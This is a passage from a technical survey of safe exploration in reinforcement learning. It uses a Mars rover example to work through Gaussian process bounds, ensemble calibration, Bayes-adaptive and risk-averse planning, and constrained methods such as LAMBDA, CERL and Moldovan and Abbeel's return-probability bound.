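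|f(z) − f(z′)| ≤ ‖f‖ √( k(z, z) + k(z′, z′) − 2k(z, z′) )

Suppose the rover's designers assume that the norm is at most B = 2. The sideways push can then change by at most 0.2 centimetres over 10 centimetres of ground. A change of 1 centimetre over that distance would need a norm of at least 10, and no finite norm allows a sudden jump. The assumption rules out such steep changes before the rover has taken any measurements.

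Vignola and colleagues assume that the kernel and B are known and that the noise is Gaussian. For n measurements of a system with d coordinates, they use the multiplier

β_n = B + √( 2( γ_n + 1 + ln(d/δ) ) )

The multiplier is larger for rougher functions, richer kernels and stricter confidence requirements. The rover has B = 2, γ₁ = 2.31 and d = 1, so δ = 0.05 gives β₁ = 5.55. At the measured spot, the plausible push is between 0.24 and 1.34 centimetres. If the rover can tolerate 1.5 centimetres, this spot is safe. A quarter of a metre away, the upper bound is 2.24 centimetres, so the rover can't yet classify that ground as safe.

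Suppose an earlier trip also recorded a measurement of 0.8 half a metre further on. The multiplier rises to 6.15, but the standard deviation midway between the two measurements falls from 0.26 to 0.085, so the upper bound there is now 1.34 centimetres. The rover can conclude that the ground in between is safe without measuring it.

The guarantee is conservative. With only one measurement, the bounds half a metre away are 2.66 centimetres either side of the mean, even though a norm of at most 2 limits the push to 2 centimetres in either direction without any data. An agent can combine the two by keeping only the values that satisfy both limits.

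Berkenkamp contrasts this approach with the Bayesian one, which treats f as a random draw from the Gaussian process and derives a multiplier from that assumption and some extra continuity conditions. The norm-based bound treats f as fixed but unknown, and holds for any f whose norm is at most B.

Some methods use the belief without proving that it is calibrated. Polymenakos (2020), in *Safe Model Based Policy Search*, relies on the Gaussian process's variance and doesn't try to bound the model's error, because that would require assumptions about the system. Goodall and Belardinelli estimate the length scales from the data, whereas the bound requires a kernel known in advance. Whether a safety guarantee still holds when the kernel or norm bound is wrong is a separate question.

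### Ensembles of neural networks

The matrix in the Gaussian process formulas grows with every measurement, so these models require a lot of computation for large datasets. For complex robots, researchers often use an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks trained on the same task. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which each network learns from a different random resample of the data and predicts both a mean and a variance for the next state. The predicted variance represents the randomness of the system, and differences between the networks represent epistemic uncertainty.

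*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, measures the disagreement among M networks f₁, …, f_M by their average squared distance from the ensemble mean:

u(z) = (1/M) Σ ‖f_m(z) − μ(z)‖², where μ(z) = (1/M) Σ f_m(z)

If five networks predict a next position of 4.9, 5, 5, 5 and 5.1, the mean is 5 and the disagreement is 0.004. If they predict 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the mean is still 5 but the disagreement is 2.

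This number measures how much the prediction depends on random parts of training, such as the starting weights and the resampling. Near the data, the networks' predictions tend to agree because all the networks are fitted to much the same observations. Further away, the predictions can differ, but they don't have to. Five networks trained only on the flat ground before a cliff might all wrongly predict that the flat ground continues, and their disagreement would be low. A Gaussian process with the kernel in the hillside example can't report such low uncertainty far from the data, because its standard deviation always returns to the prior value there.

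Frauenknecht and colleagues consider disagreement between an ensemble's networks a good indicator of model error if the networks have enough capacity to represent the real system. If they don't, they may all make the same error, however much data they have. Ensembles also have no formula like the one for β_n, which turns an assumption about the true dynamics into a bound on the error. Berkenkamp notes that ensembles are difficult to analyse theoretically, and that practitioners may trust them enough to assume they are calibrated.

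An ensemble can also serve as a belief in the strict sense if each network has a probability. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) starts with equal probabilities, multiplies each one by the likelihood that network gave the latest observation, and rescales them to sum to 1. If three networks gave it likelihoods of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their probabilities change from one third each to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A second observation with the same likelihoods changes them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Only networks in the ensemble can receive probability, so if all of them are wrong about the cliff, the probability will still concentrate on a wrong one.

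### How well calibrated are learned models?

When there is no proof that a model's error bars are valid, researchers can check them against data. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the model is calibrated, about 68 per cent of the true values lie within one predicted standard deviation of the predicted mean and about 95 per cent within two. These checks are especially important in reinforcement learning, because a policy trained to maximise predicted reward tends to exploit the errors in its model.

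In *HopCast*, Shahid and Fleming (2025) tested ensembles on five simulated systems, including a predator-prey model, at three levels of noise. The ensembles predicted many steps ahead by feeding each prediction back in as the next input. For nine prediction intervals, from 10 to 90 per cent, the researchers compared the share of true values that should fall inside the interval with the share that did. The calibration error is the sum of the nine squared differences, so an ensemble that was off by 10 percentage points on every interval would score 0.09.

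The result depended heavily on how the ensemble carried uncertainty from one step to the next. Drawing a random next state from the prediction at each step gave an average error of 0.075. Passing on only the mean gave 0.21, and merging the networks' predictions into a single normal distribution at every step gave 0.68, equivalent to missing each interval by about 27 points. Adding networks widened the intervals only up to a point, so a model still overconfident at that point remained overconfident with more networks.

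HopCast predicts a model's errors from those the model made in similar situations, and it had an average error of 0.046. But better calibration did little to increase reward. When HopCast replaced the best ensemble in a planning algorithm, the score on a simulated running robot rose from 7,100 to 7,170, and the scores on two of the other three tasks fell slightly. These experiments did not test safety, where an interval that is too narrow could allow a crash.

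In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested an ensemble of five networks that Li, Krause and Hutter had released for a four-legged robot, and found it too confident even one step ahead. Shahid and Fleming assume that ensembles are calibrated at that range. Only 16 per cent of the true values lay within one standard deviation of the ensemble's prediction, and the standard deviation would have to be 6.6 times larger to reach the 68 per cent expected under a normal distribution. At 100 steps, or two seconds of movement, the share was 4.6 per cent.

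Part of the problem was the design of the ensemble. The five networks shared 89 per cent of their parameters, which limited how much their predictions could differ, and the released code fed the average prediction back to all of them at every step. When Singh instead fed each network its own predictions, the share at 100 steps rose to 33 per cent. Networks that Singh trained independently did better than ones with shared parameters but were still overconfident.

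The disagreement did rank the errors well. Over 100 steps, its rank correlation with the actual error was 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. A ranking can help an agent decide where to explore, because for that the agent only needs to know which predictions are less certain. To decide how close it can drive to a cliff, it also needs to know how large the error might be.

A larger multiplier could correct the scale, but the factor needed grew from 6.6 at one step to 42 at 368 steps, so no single value worked. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) relies on recalibration only for predictions one step ahead. Singh fitted a separate multiplier for each number of steps on nine recordings and tested it on the tenth recording. This brought the share within one standard deviation close to 68 per cent. The evidence was mixed on recordings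 the networks had not seen in training.

Singh studied only one robot with one gait and trained no policy, so the effect of these errors on behaviour is unknown. Even after the correction, 16 per cent of the true values at 100 steps were more than two standard deviations from the prediction, about three times the 5 per cent expected of a calibrated model.

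## How a belief is turned into a decision

An agent can't choose an action from its beliefs alone, even if they are perfectly calibrated. Suppose a rover has to make ten trips between its lander and a drilling site. The short path earns 10 points per trip if the ground is firm, but soft ground would trap the rover permanently on its first crossing, before it earned any points. The rover believes the ground is firm with probability 0.95. The long path is certain to be safe and earns 6 points per trip. Before its first trip, the rover can push a probe into the ground, which lowers its score by 1 point and reveals whether the short path is firm.

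Without discounting, the expected values are:

- Short path on every trip: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- Long path on every trip: 10 × 6 = 60
- Probe, then the short path if the ground is firm and the long path if it is soft: −1 + 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 60 = 97

Probing is the best plan. In one case out of twenty, it saves the rover, which can then still earn 60 points on the long path. That adds 3 points on average, and probing subtracts only 1. The designer doesn't need to add an exploration bonus, because the information is valuable whenever it can change what the rover does next.

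### The belief as part of the state

To find such plans in general, a planner has to predict how the agent's belief will change. Exact Bayesian planning does this by making the belief part of the state. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, call the enlarged problem a *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*. Its state is a pair (s, b), where s is the ordinary state and b is the belief about the dynamics. Given this belief, the probability that action a leads to s′ is the average over all possible dynamics P:

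p_b(s′ | s, a) = E_{P∼b}[ P(s′ | s, a) ]

The value of a state and belief then satisfies the usual recursion:

V(s, b) = max_a [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p_b(s′ | s, a) V(s′, b′) ]

Here b′ is the belief that Bayes' rule gives after the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′. The true dynamics are unknown, but the dynamics of the enlarged problem follow from the agent's prior belief, so ordinary planning can in principle solve the enlarged problem. The solution is the *Bayes-optimal* policy, which earns the most reward on average over the agent's belief.

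When the rover uses its probe, it stays where it is, but its belief that the ground is firm changes from 0.95 to either 1 or 0. (The reading counts as part of s′.) The value is 100 at a belief of 1 and 60 at a belief of 0. The average of these, weighted by 0.95 and 0.05, is 98, and using the probe gives a reward of −1.

Giving up some immediate reward can also be worthwhile when the evidence gained is weaker. In a test problem from Guez and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chooses between a certain reward of 0.5 and a gamble that gives 1 with an unknown probability. If the agent's belief has counts of 17 successes and 19 failures, the gamble gives only 0.47 on average. With γ = 0.95, the Bayes-optimal agent still gambles, though the margin is tiny (a value of 10.088 against 10.084). A good run would reveal a better option for all later rounds, and after a bad run the agent can go back to the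 certain reward, which a trapped rover cannot do.

### Searching over sampled worlds

Exact planning is possible for the rover because only one fact is unknown. With four actions and five possible results for each, a history can continue in 20 ways at every step, which gives about 10 trillion histories over ten steps. Different histories can lead to different beliefs, and the planner must compute a value for each belief.

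The algorithm of Guez and colleagues, *Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning* (BAMCP), explores only the promising parts of this tree. Before each real action, it repeats four steps until its planning time runs out:

1. Draw one dynamics model from the current belief.
2. Simulate a run in that model from the present state. At each point, choose the action with the highest Q + c√(ln N / N_a), where Q is the average return of the action in earlier simulations, N is the number of simulations that reached this point and N_a is the number that chose this action there. The constant c controls how often the search tries neglected actions.
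3. When the run reaches a history that is new to the tree, add it and finish the run with a simple default policy.
4. Update the averages of all actions chosen in the tree.

The agent then takes the action with the highest average, updates its belief with the real result and searches again. It can try neglected actions during the search without doing damage, because the search happens only in simulation.

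BAMCP never updates the belief during a simulation, but the simulations that reach each point in the tree still reflect the correct belief. Suppose two worlds are equally probable, and a crossing succeeds with probability 0.9 in the first and 0.5 in the second. Of 1,000 simulations that try the crossing, about 500 take place in each world. About 450 succeed in the first world and about 250 in the second. The first world therefore accounts for about 64 per cent of the successes, which matches the probability that Bayes' rule gives it after one success.

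This works only if the simulation hides from the agent which world the algorithm has drawn. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also uses this condition in its proof. If the simulation revealed to the rover whether the ground was firm, the mission's estimated value would be 98 and the rover would never use a probe.

Sampling this way is especially useful when the belief links many states and each update takes a lot of computation. BAMCP also samples only the parts of a model that the simulation needs, which made it 35 times faster in a maze with 264 states. It collected 965 points in that maze, compared with 818 for the best earlier result and 185 for a method that plans with average dynamics and an exploration bonus. BAMCP could also handle an infinite grid. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains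 that planning time limits the algorithm more than the number of states does.

These experiments measured only reward. BAMCP converges to the Bayes-optimal policy only as the number of simulations grows without limit, and this is its weak point for safety. If a dangerous world has a probability of 1 per cent, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of 100 simulations will draw it. Guez and colleagues also warn that the search can be misled for a long time when the best plan lies behind a region of low reward.

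### Planning with average or worst-case dynamics

A cheaper approach is to replace the belief with a single model. One candidate is the average dynamics p_b, which the exact recursion also uses for its next step. The difference is that exact planning updates the belief afterwards. One successful crossing proves that the ground is firm, so the other nine trips on the short path are certain to succeed, and the path is worth 0.95 × (10 + 90) = 95. An average-model planner applies the 0.95 afresh to every trip:

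10 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁰) ≈ 76

It gives the probe no value, because the average model still has a 5 per cent risk on each trip whatever the reading.

The error that made repeated attempts at a climb look too safe here makes repeated crossings look too dangerous.

The error can also change the order of the rover's actions. With 20 trips to make, the average-model planner takes the long path for the first 11, because it treats the risk as recurring and delays it until fewer trips remain to be lost. But waiting doesn't make the ground firmer, and the long path reveals nothing about it. The rover earns 151.5 points on average, even if it updates its belief after every real crossing, whereas probing at the start would earn 195. Moldovan and Abbeel keep the average model but correct it with a penalty wherever the dynamics are uncertain.

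The other candidate is the worst model in the plausible set. If soft ground is plausible, a worst-case planner values the short path at 0 and the long path at 60. Without a probe, it keeps taking the long path because it never collects evidence that could rule out soft ground. Making a probe available doesn't change this choice if the planner maximises its worst-case reward. On soft ground it would take the long path anyway, so probing would only reduce its reward from 60 to 59.

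| Plan for ten trips | Bayesian value | Value under average dynamics | Value in the worst world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short path | 95 | 76 | 0 |
| Probe, then choose | 97 | 75 | 59 |
| Long path | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Wachi and Sui similarly note that the safest policy for a Mars rover is often to stay put, but then it does no science. A less restrictive approach applies the worst case only to the safety requirement. If the rover must avoid getting trapped in either world, it cannot take the short path without probing first. It then compares the other two plans by their expected reward and chooses to probe.

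### When expected reward is enough

If the rover has only one trip to make, the short path is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 and probing is worth −1 + 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 6 = 8.8. The Bayes-optimal rover now takes the short path without probing. Saving the rover is worth only 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 points, because it has no later trips to lose.

More generally, if the ground is soft with probability q and n trips remain, the probe uses 1 point and saves 6qn points on average. At q = 0.05, it is worthwhile if at least four trips remain. With ten trips left, it is worthwhile only if q is above 1.7 per cent, so a rover that assigns soft ground a probability of 1 per cent will skip the probe and accept the risk.

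Expected reward alone therefore protects an agent when a disaster would lose it a lot of future reward and it can learn about the danger first while giving up little reward. Without the probe, even the rover with ten trips takes the short path, because 95 is more than 60. Towards the end of a mission, or with heavy discounting, there is little future reward to protect. Damage to something that the reward leaves out, such as another team's instrument, doesn't affect the decision.

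In these cases the designers need a separate constraint. If they cap the failure probability below 5 per cent, the rover can no longer take the short path on every single-trip mission without probing it first. They could also add a penalty for losing the rover. Probing lowers the expected reward by 0.7 points and removes a 5 per cent chance of loss, so any penalty above 0.7 / 0.05 = 14 points would make the rover probe.

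### Adding a cost budget

Constrained Bayesian planning combines the enlarged state with the cost budget of a CMDP. It averages both reward and cost over the belief and over random outcomes.

Suppose getting trapped has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.02. For a single trip, the best policy is to choose at random, taking the short path unprobed with probability 0.4 and probing with probability 0.6. The chance of getting trapped is then 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, and the expected reward is 0.4 × 9.5 + 0.6 × 8.8 = 9.08. The two options are equally good when the penalty weight λ is 14. The optimal policy for a CMDP is usually random like this. Under this budget, the rover takes the short path unprobed on 40 per cent of its missions, so designers who want it to probe every time have to forbid that option outright.

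Kim, Kim and Poupart (2012), in *Cost-Sensitive Exploration in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, keep track of how much cost the agent may still incur. If d_t is the remaining budget and c_t the cost at step t, then

d_{t+1} = (d_t − c_t) / γ

Dividing by γ compensates for the discounting of later costs. With γ = 0.95, each step without cost increases the remaining budget by about 5 per cent. In a maze where moving used up a battery, this growth represented recharging, and the agent waited at its charging station between collecting two flags. A growing budget makes less sense when the cost is damage, because an agent could then wait until it was allowed to do more harm.

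Lee, Jang and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Linear Programming*, solve the problem with a *linear programme*, an optimisation in which the objective and all constraints are weighted sums of the variables. Each variable y(s, b, a) is the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s with belief b:

maximise Σ r(s, a) y(s, b, a) subject to Σ c(s, a) y(s, b, a) ≤ d

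Further constraints ensure that the agent leaves each combination of state and belief as often as it arrives there. There are infinitely many possible beliefs, so the algorithm works with a finite sample. When an observation leads to a belief outside the sample, the algorithm replaces that belief with a randomly chosen nearby one from the sample.

Lee and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error in expected reward, which shrinks as the sample covers the beliefs more densely. But the bound is loose. With γ = 0.99, rewards and costs between 0 and 1, and a budget 50 above the lowest achievable cost, the bound is 29,700ε, where ε is the largest distance to a sampled belief. The total reward can't exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.0034. It also doesn't guarantee that the policy will stay within its budget when the agent runs it.

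In the experiments, the policies were mostly more cautious than necessary. One task rewards the agent for reaching a goal near a cliff and assigns a cost to being close to the edge. The agent knew everything about the dynamics except how often it would slip. When the cost budget was reduced from 100 to 30, its reward fell only from 166 to 150, because it could take a detour. Its actual cost under the smaller budget was 26. With the same budget of 30, the earlier algorithm of Kim and colleagues incurred a cost of 55 and earned a reward of −105. When the slip probability could differ between the four directions, the agent of Lee and colleagues had more to learn and behaved more cautiously, with a cost of 22 and a reward of 147.

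The approximation worked less well for balancing a pole on a cart, where the cost was the cart's distance from the centre. With a budget of 30, the programme predicted a cost of 30.0, but the actual cost was 7.0. The agent gave up reward to reduce a cost that was already far below its limit.

Linear programmes of this kind are also useful when the dynamics are known but the state is hidden. *LP-based solution methods for constrained POMDPs* (2022) mentions patient treatment and robot navigation as applications of such budgeted planning.

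### Planning for the worst outcomes

A limit on expected cost still allows a rare disaster, so Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, maximise the conditional value at risk of the reward. At level α, this is the average reward over the worst fraction α of outcomes, whether they are bad because the environment is unfavourable or because the agent was unlucky.

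For the rover with a single trip and α = 0.2, the worst fifth of outcomes on the short path consists of the 5 per cent in which it gets trapped and another 15 per cent in which it earns 10, for an average of 7.5. The average is 8.0 for probing and 6 for the long path, so the risk-averse rover probes even though it has no later trips to protect. At α = 0.05, the average includes only outcomes in the soft world, and the rover takes the long path without probing. An agent that is too risk-averse can therefore lose its reason to learn, as the worst-case planner does.

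Rigter and colleagues compute this value as a game against an adversary that can make bad outcomes more likely. The adversary can multiply the probability of any complete outcome by at most 1/α. At α = 0.2, it can raise the probability of soft ground from 0.05 to 0.25. The short path is then worth 0.75 × 10 = 7.5, the same as the average over the worst fifth. The limit applies to both kinds of uncertainty combined, so the more the adversary raises the probability of unfavourable dynamics, the less it can raise the probability of bad luck within them.

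Their algorithm, RA-BAMCP, adds the adversary's moves to the search tree. They tested it on a betting game in which the agent starts with 10 units of money and has six chances to bet. The agent doesn't know the probability of winning, but its prior favours a high one. Ordinary BAMCP finished with an average of 59.4 units overall, but an average of zero in the worst 3 per cent of games. RA-BAMCP at α = 0.03 averaged 10.00 overall and 9.98 in the worst 3 per cent, so it gained almost nothing from betting.

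A risk-averse planner that used average dynamics at the same α also finished with nothing in the worst 3 per cent of games. It treated the bets as independent and so underestimated the chance of losing several in a row. At α = 0.2, it finished with 19.3 units in the worst fifth of games, compared with 20.1 for RA-BAMCP, a difference within the statistical error.

In a navigation task with unknown travel times, RA-BAMCP at α = 0.2 raised the average reward in the worst fifth of journeys from 21.5 to 27.8, but its overall average was 38.3, compared with 50.2 for ordinary BAMCP. RA-BAMCP is also harder to scale up because its adversary requires the exact probabilities at every point in the tree. The algorithm therefore has to update the belief at each point, which BAMCP's main shortcut avoids.

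### Pessimism in learned world models

None of these planners could work directly with a robot's camera images. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) describes LAMBDA, an algorithm that learns a *world model*. This is a neural network that compresses images into an internal state and predicts how that state will change. LAMBDA represents its belief by fitting a normal distribution to the weights the network takes on during training. It then draws five sets of weights from this distribution, each of which gives a plausible world model.

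LAMBDA simulates the same policy in all five models and keeps the highest estimate of reward and the highest estimate of cost. If J_r(π, p) and J_c(π, p) are the expected total reward and cost of policy π under dynamics p, and 𝒫 is the plausible set, the problem it tries to solve is

maximise max_{p∈𝒫} J_r(π, p) subject to max_{p∈𝒫} J_c(π, p) ≤ d

For example, suppose the five models predict costs of 12, 15, 18, 22 and 31 for a policy, and the budget is 25. The average, 19.6, is within the budget, but LAMBDA uses the highest prediction, 31, so it must change the policy. Optimism about reward encourages LAMBDA to try promising behaviour within the limits set by its pessimism about cost.

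If one world in twenty is dangerous, 77 per cent of random samples of five contain only harmless ones, so the maximum over five models is not a worst-case guarantee, even if the belief is correct. LAMBDA also doesn't treat its belief about the dynamics as part of the state, so it relies on optimism to explore instead of calculating the value of an observation.

As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six Safety Gym tasks with a safety budget of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. It was the only algorithm whose final policy met the budget in all six tasks. It trained for 1 or 2 million steps, while most of the results for the model-free algorithms came from 10 million. It failed to learn one task, in which the robot had to push a box to a goal that it couldn't always see. Removing the safety constraint brought little or no extra reward in several tasks.

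LAMBDA found policies that were safer and earned more reward than those from a version that averaged the five models. The two versions treated both reward and cost differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from pessimism about cost.

LAMBDA was no safer than the other algorithms while it was learning, with a similar average cost over the whole of training. One likely reason is the way it enforces the budget. After each update of the policy, it adjusts the penalty weight λ by the rule

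λ ← max( 0, λ + μ(J_c − d) )

where J_c is the pessimistic estimate of cost and μ > 0 controls the size of the adjustment. The penalty rises only when the estimated cost is over the budget. LAMBDA also begins with data from a random policy or an earlier dataset, and As and colleagues left open how to satisfy the constraint from the start.

CERL, a successor that As, Krause and Sukhija (2024) present in *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization*, addresses this problem. It represents its belief by an ensemble of world models and again judges cost by the worst of them. But instead of a penalty that reacts to violations, it uses a *logarithmic barrier* and maximises

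J_r + η ln( d − J_c )

where η > 0 sets the strength of the barrier. (The paper prints a minus sign before η, which would suit a quantity to be minimised.) As the cost approaches the budget, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity. With η = 1, one more unit of cost reduces the objective by about 0.1 when the margin is 10, but the slope is ten times as steep when the margin is 1. The optimiser also takes smaller steps near the limit, so a policy that starts within the budget should stay there.

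As and colleagues compared CERL with LAMBDA and Constrained Policy Optimization on three Safety Gym tasks with extra obstacles. CERL stayed within the budget throughout training, while the other two took about 1.5 million steps, or 1,500 episodes, to meet it. At the end of training, CERL was safer than both on all three tasks and earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA on one. As and colleagues believe the new optimiser was crucial, but CERL also estimates its uncertainty differently from LAMBDA, and they didn't test the two changes separately.

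The results also do not guarantee safety. The learning curves show the median of five runs, which can stay within the budget even if two of the runs exceed it. The optimiser's theory assumes a safe initial policy, smooth dynamics and unbiased gradient estimates, and As and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are hard to satisfy in practice. CERL limits only the expected cost per episode, and a budget of 25 would be far too high if a single unsafe step could destroy the robot.

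## Planning a way out together with a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel have the agent plan an outbound policy and a return policy before every step, instead of limiting expected cost. Their algorithm replaces the NP-hard return criterion with a lower bound on the probability of returning home, and ordinary planning methods can compute this bound.

### One round of the algorithm

The agent repeats five steps:

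1. Update the belief with the latest observations and make the present state the home state s₀.
2. For each state and action, compute the average dynamics p, an exploration bonus ξ(s, a) and a correction σ(s, a). The correction is zero where the agent knows the dynamics and negative where it doesn't.
3. Find the best return policy under the average dynamics. Arriving home earns 1 point and ends the trip, and every action on the way earns σ(s, a). The resulting value v(s) is a lower bound on the probability of getting home from s.
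4. Find the outbound policy that collects the most reward and bonus while satisfying a safety constraint.
5. Take one action and start again, until the bonus is zero everywhere.

The constraint in step 4 is

E[ Σ γᵗ ( (1 − γ) v(s_t) + γ σ(s_t, a_t) ) ] ≥ δ

where δ is the safety level and the agent moves according to the average dynamics. The recall comes at step t with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ, so the first term averages v over the places where the recall might find the agent. The second term lowers the total for every outbound action whose result is uncertain.

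The outbound problem depends on the return policy only through v. The agent can therefore solve step 3 first, as an ordinary decision problem. It can then treat v as fixed in step 4, a constrained problem that a linear programme can solve. R-MAX or any other method that explores with bonuses can supply ξ.

Because step 1 resets the home state, the safety level applies to each plan, not to the whole mission. A rover that planned at a level of 0.98 might make 50 moves, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of cutting off the way back to the previous square. The whole route back to the lander would then have only a 36 per cent chance of still being open. But resetting the home state also means that an agent that can stay where it is always has at least one safe plan.

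### Correcting the average dynamics

A planner that uses average dynamics treats ignorance as chance, so it can greatly overestimate the probability of return. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that a suitable penalty turns this estimate into a lower bound. Their theorem applies to any total reward whose expected value lies between 0 and 1 in every possible world, under every policy and from every starting state. The probability of getting home has this property. If P is the true dynamics and p the average over the belief, the correction is

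σ(s, a) = Σ E[ min( 0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a) ) ]

where the sum is over all next states s′ and the average is over the belief. If the agent plans with p and adds σ to every reward, the value it computes is never higher than the true average over its belief.

The proof starts from a different correction, which would make the two values exactly equal:

Σ E[ ( P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a) ) × V_P(s′) ]

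Here V_P(s′) is the value of the next state if P is the true world. The exact correction is negative if an action tends to lead to a state in just those worlds where that state has low value. For example, a rover that fails to climb a slope stays at the bottom, and this is most likely in worlds where the slope is impossible to climb.

An ordinary planner can't use the exact correction, because V_P depends on the policy the planner is still looking for. But V_P lies between 0 and 1, so the product (P − p)V_P is at least 0 where P is larger than p, and at least P − p where P is smaller. Replacing each product by this minimum gives σ, which doesn't depend on the policy. Since σ is never higher than the exact correction, the resulting value is never too high.

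The correction is zero when the transition probabilities are known, even if the outcomes are random. If each attempt to climb a sandy slope is known to succeed with probability 0.8, then P equals p in every possible world and σ is zero. The planner correctly calculates that a rover with unlimited attempts will eventually reach the top.

### A slope that may be blocked

Suppose instead that the way home leads up a slope that is open with probability 0.8 and otherwise blocked for good. Under the average dynamics, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 and leaves the rover at the bottom with probability 0.2. Without a correction, the value v of being at the bottom satisfies

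v = 0.8 + 0.2v

so v = 1. The planner expects the rover to get home for certain, because it can keep trying. The true probability is 0.8.

To find σ, the planner looks at both possible results of an attempt. The probability of arriving home is 0 in the blocked world, which is 0.8 below average, and that world has probability 0.2. This contributes −0.16. The probability of staying at the bottom is 0 in the open world, which is 0.2 below average, and that world has probability 0.8. This contributes another −0.16, so σ = −0.32 for each attempt, and

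v = 0.8 + 0.2v − 0.32

which gives v = 0.6. The bound puts the probability of failure at 0.4, twice the true value of 0.2. The exact correction would be −0.16, because arriving home has the same value in both worlds and needs no correction. With −0.16 in place of −0.32, the equation gives the correct answer, 0.8.

For a slope that is open with probability q, the bound is 2q − 1, which doubles the failure probability. A rover with a safety level of 0.98 would need to be 99 per cent sure of the slope. The bound is even looser when one unknown affects several moves. Suppose the way home crosses ten slopes that are either all open, with probability 0.98, or all blocked. The true probability of return is 0.98, but the bound subtracts 0.04 for each slope and gives 0.6.

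This conservatism changed the agent's behaviour in a small grid world where moving east had a return probability of 0.8. Moldovan and Abbeel report that the agent moved east only at safety levels of 0.6 or below. At a level of 1, it stayed away even though the exploration bonuses were much higher in the east.

The solution of a constrained problem is usually a random policy, so a safety level between 0.6 and 1 allows a compromise in principle. Suppose γ = 0.99, the level is 0.8 and the agent's only alternative is to wait at home. The best policy is then to go east with a probability of about 1 per cent at each step, so that the agent is still at home about half the time when the recall comes. In practice, such policies sometimes produced random walks that explored inefficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore made the agent choose the safest action to which the policy gave a positive probability,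 which in this example is waiting.

The correction also applies to harmless outbound moves. If the rover fails to climb from its home to a ledge, it remains at home, but the uncertainty about the climb still counts against the plan.

### Exploring a map of Mars

In the grid worlds, the agent could observe the heights of all the squares around it. In one case it did not move south-east because it had found no way back. After observing more of the map from elsewhere, it calculated that the move was safe. An explorer without a safety constraint got stuck on its third move.

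The simulated Mars rover also learned about places before going there. Its prior belief came from satellite images with an error of about a quarter of a metre. It could measure the height of ground 20 metres away with an error of about 2 centimetres, and 100 metres away with an error of about 10 centimetres. On squares 20 metres wide, a 5-degree slope rises by 1.75 metres. If the satellite images show a rise of 1.4 metres, and the height of each of the two squares has an error of a quarter of a metre, there is a 16 per cent chance that the slope is too steep. This ignores the extra uncertainty in the belief about rough ground. The bound counts the risk as double, or 32 per cent, so a cautious rover would not rely on this slope to get home. If it measured the same rise from the lower square, the risk would be almost zero.

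The terrain measured 2 kilometres by 1 kilometre and was divided into 5,000 squares. Each simulation lasted 15,000 steps. Exploration with a safety level of 1 was impossible because, under a normal distribution, even a gentle slope has a small chance of being too steep.

| Safety constraint | Drop in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
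| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

At a level of 0.70, the rover learned eleven times as much about the terrain as it did without a constraint, and more than four times as much as at 0.98. The rover therefore learned most under the loosest constraint tested and least with no constraint. Moldovan and Abbeel give only one result for each setting, so some of the differences may be due to luck. A rover that accepts a 30 per cent risk in each plan could also have been lost early.

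At a level of 0.98, the 15,000 steps required about 24 hours of planning. Planning at this speed would hardly delay a Mars rover, which travels only about 20 metres during the 16.6-minute communication delay given in the paper, but it would be far too slow for a drone. Planning time also grows with the map, because the linear programmes contain every state.

### Why the constraint improved exploration

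The unconstrained rover planned with average dynamics, so it overestimated the value of entering a crater full of unseen ground. Once stuck inside one, it could not reach the rest of the map and wasted most of its 15,000 steps. A constraint could therefore help this rover, though it could not help a perfect planner, because a constraint only removes options.

This would also explain why the constraint based on uncorrected average dynamics brought no benefit, although it increased planning time to 2.6 seconds per step. The constraint could help only with a realistic estimate of whether the rover could get back.

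The constraint also helped on random grids, where Moldovan and Abbeel varied the share of squares blocked by walls. They ran 1,000 experiments on grids of 10 by 10 squares, 500 on 20 by 20, 100 on 30 by 30 and 20 on 40 by 40. Two of the methods compared, the original R-MAX and a near-Bayesian exploration method, behaved identically here because one visit to a square reveals the result of every move from it.

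These results depend on the environments having many traps. If the agent could return from anywhere, the constraint would have no such losses to prevent, and its conservative bound could only rule out useful trips.

### Known moves, unknown dangers

In Moldovan and Abbeel's rover problem, it is unknown which moves will succeed, but a failed climb does the rover no harm. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) study the opposite case in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. The environment is deterministic, and their algorithm, SafeMDP, is given the result of every action but not which states are safe. As in Wachi and Sui's work, each state has a safety value g(s) that must be at least h, and the agent gets only noisy measurements of g(s).

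The agent represents its belief about g by a Gaussian process, which gives a lower limit l_t(s) and an upper limit u_t(s) for each state after each measurement. It keeps the tightest limits found so far, so a state that has once counted as safe never loses that status. The designers also supply a *Lipschitz constant* L, the most that g can change per unit of distance. From a set Ŝ of states that the agent may already visit, the algorithm computes three further sets:

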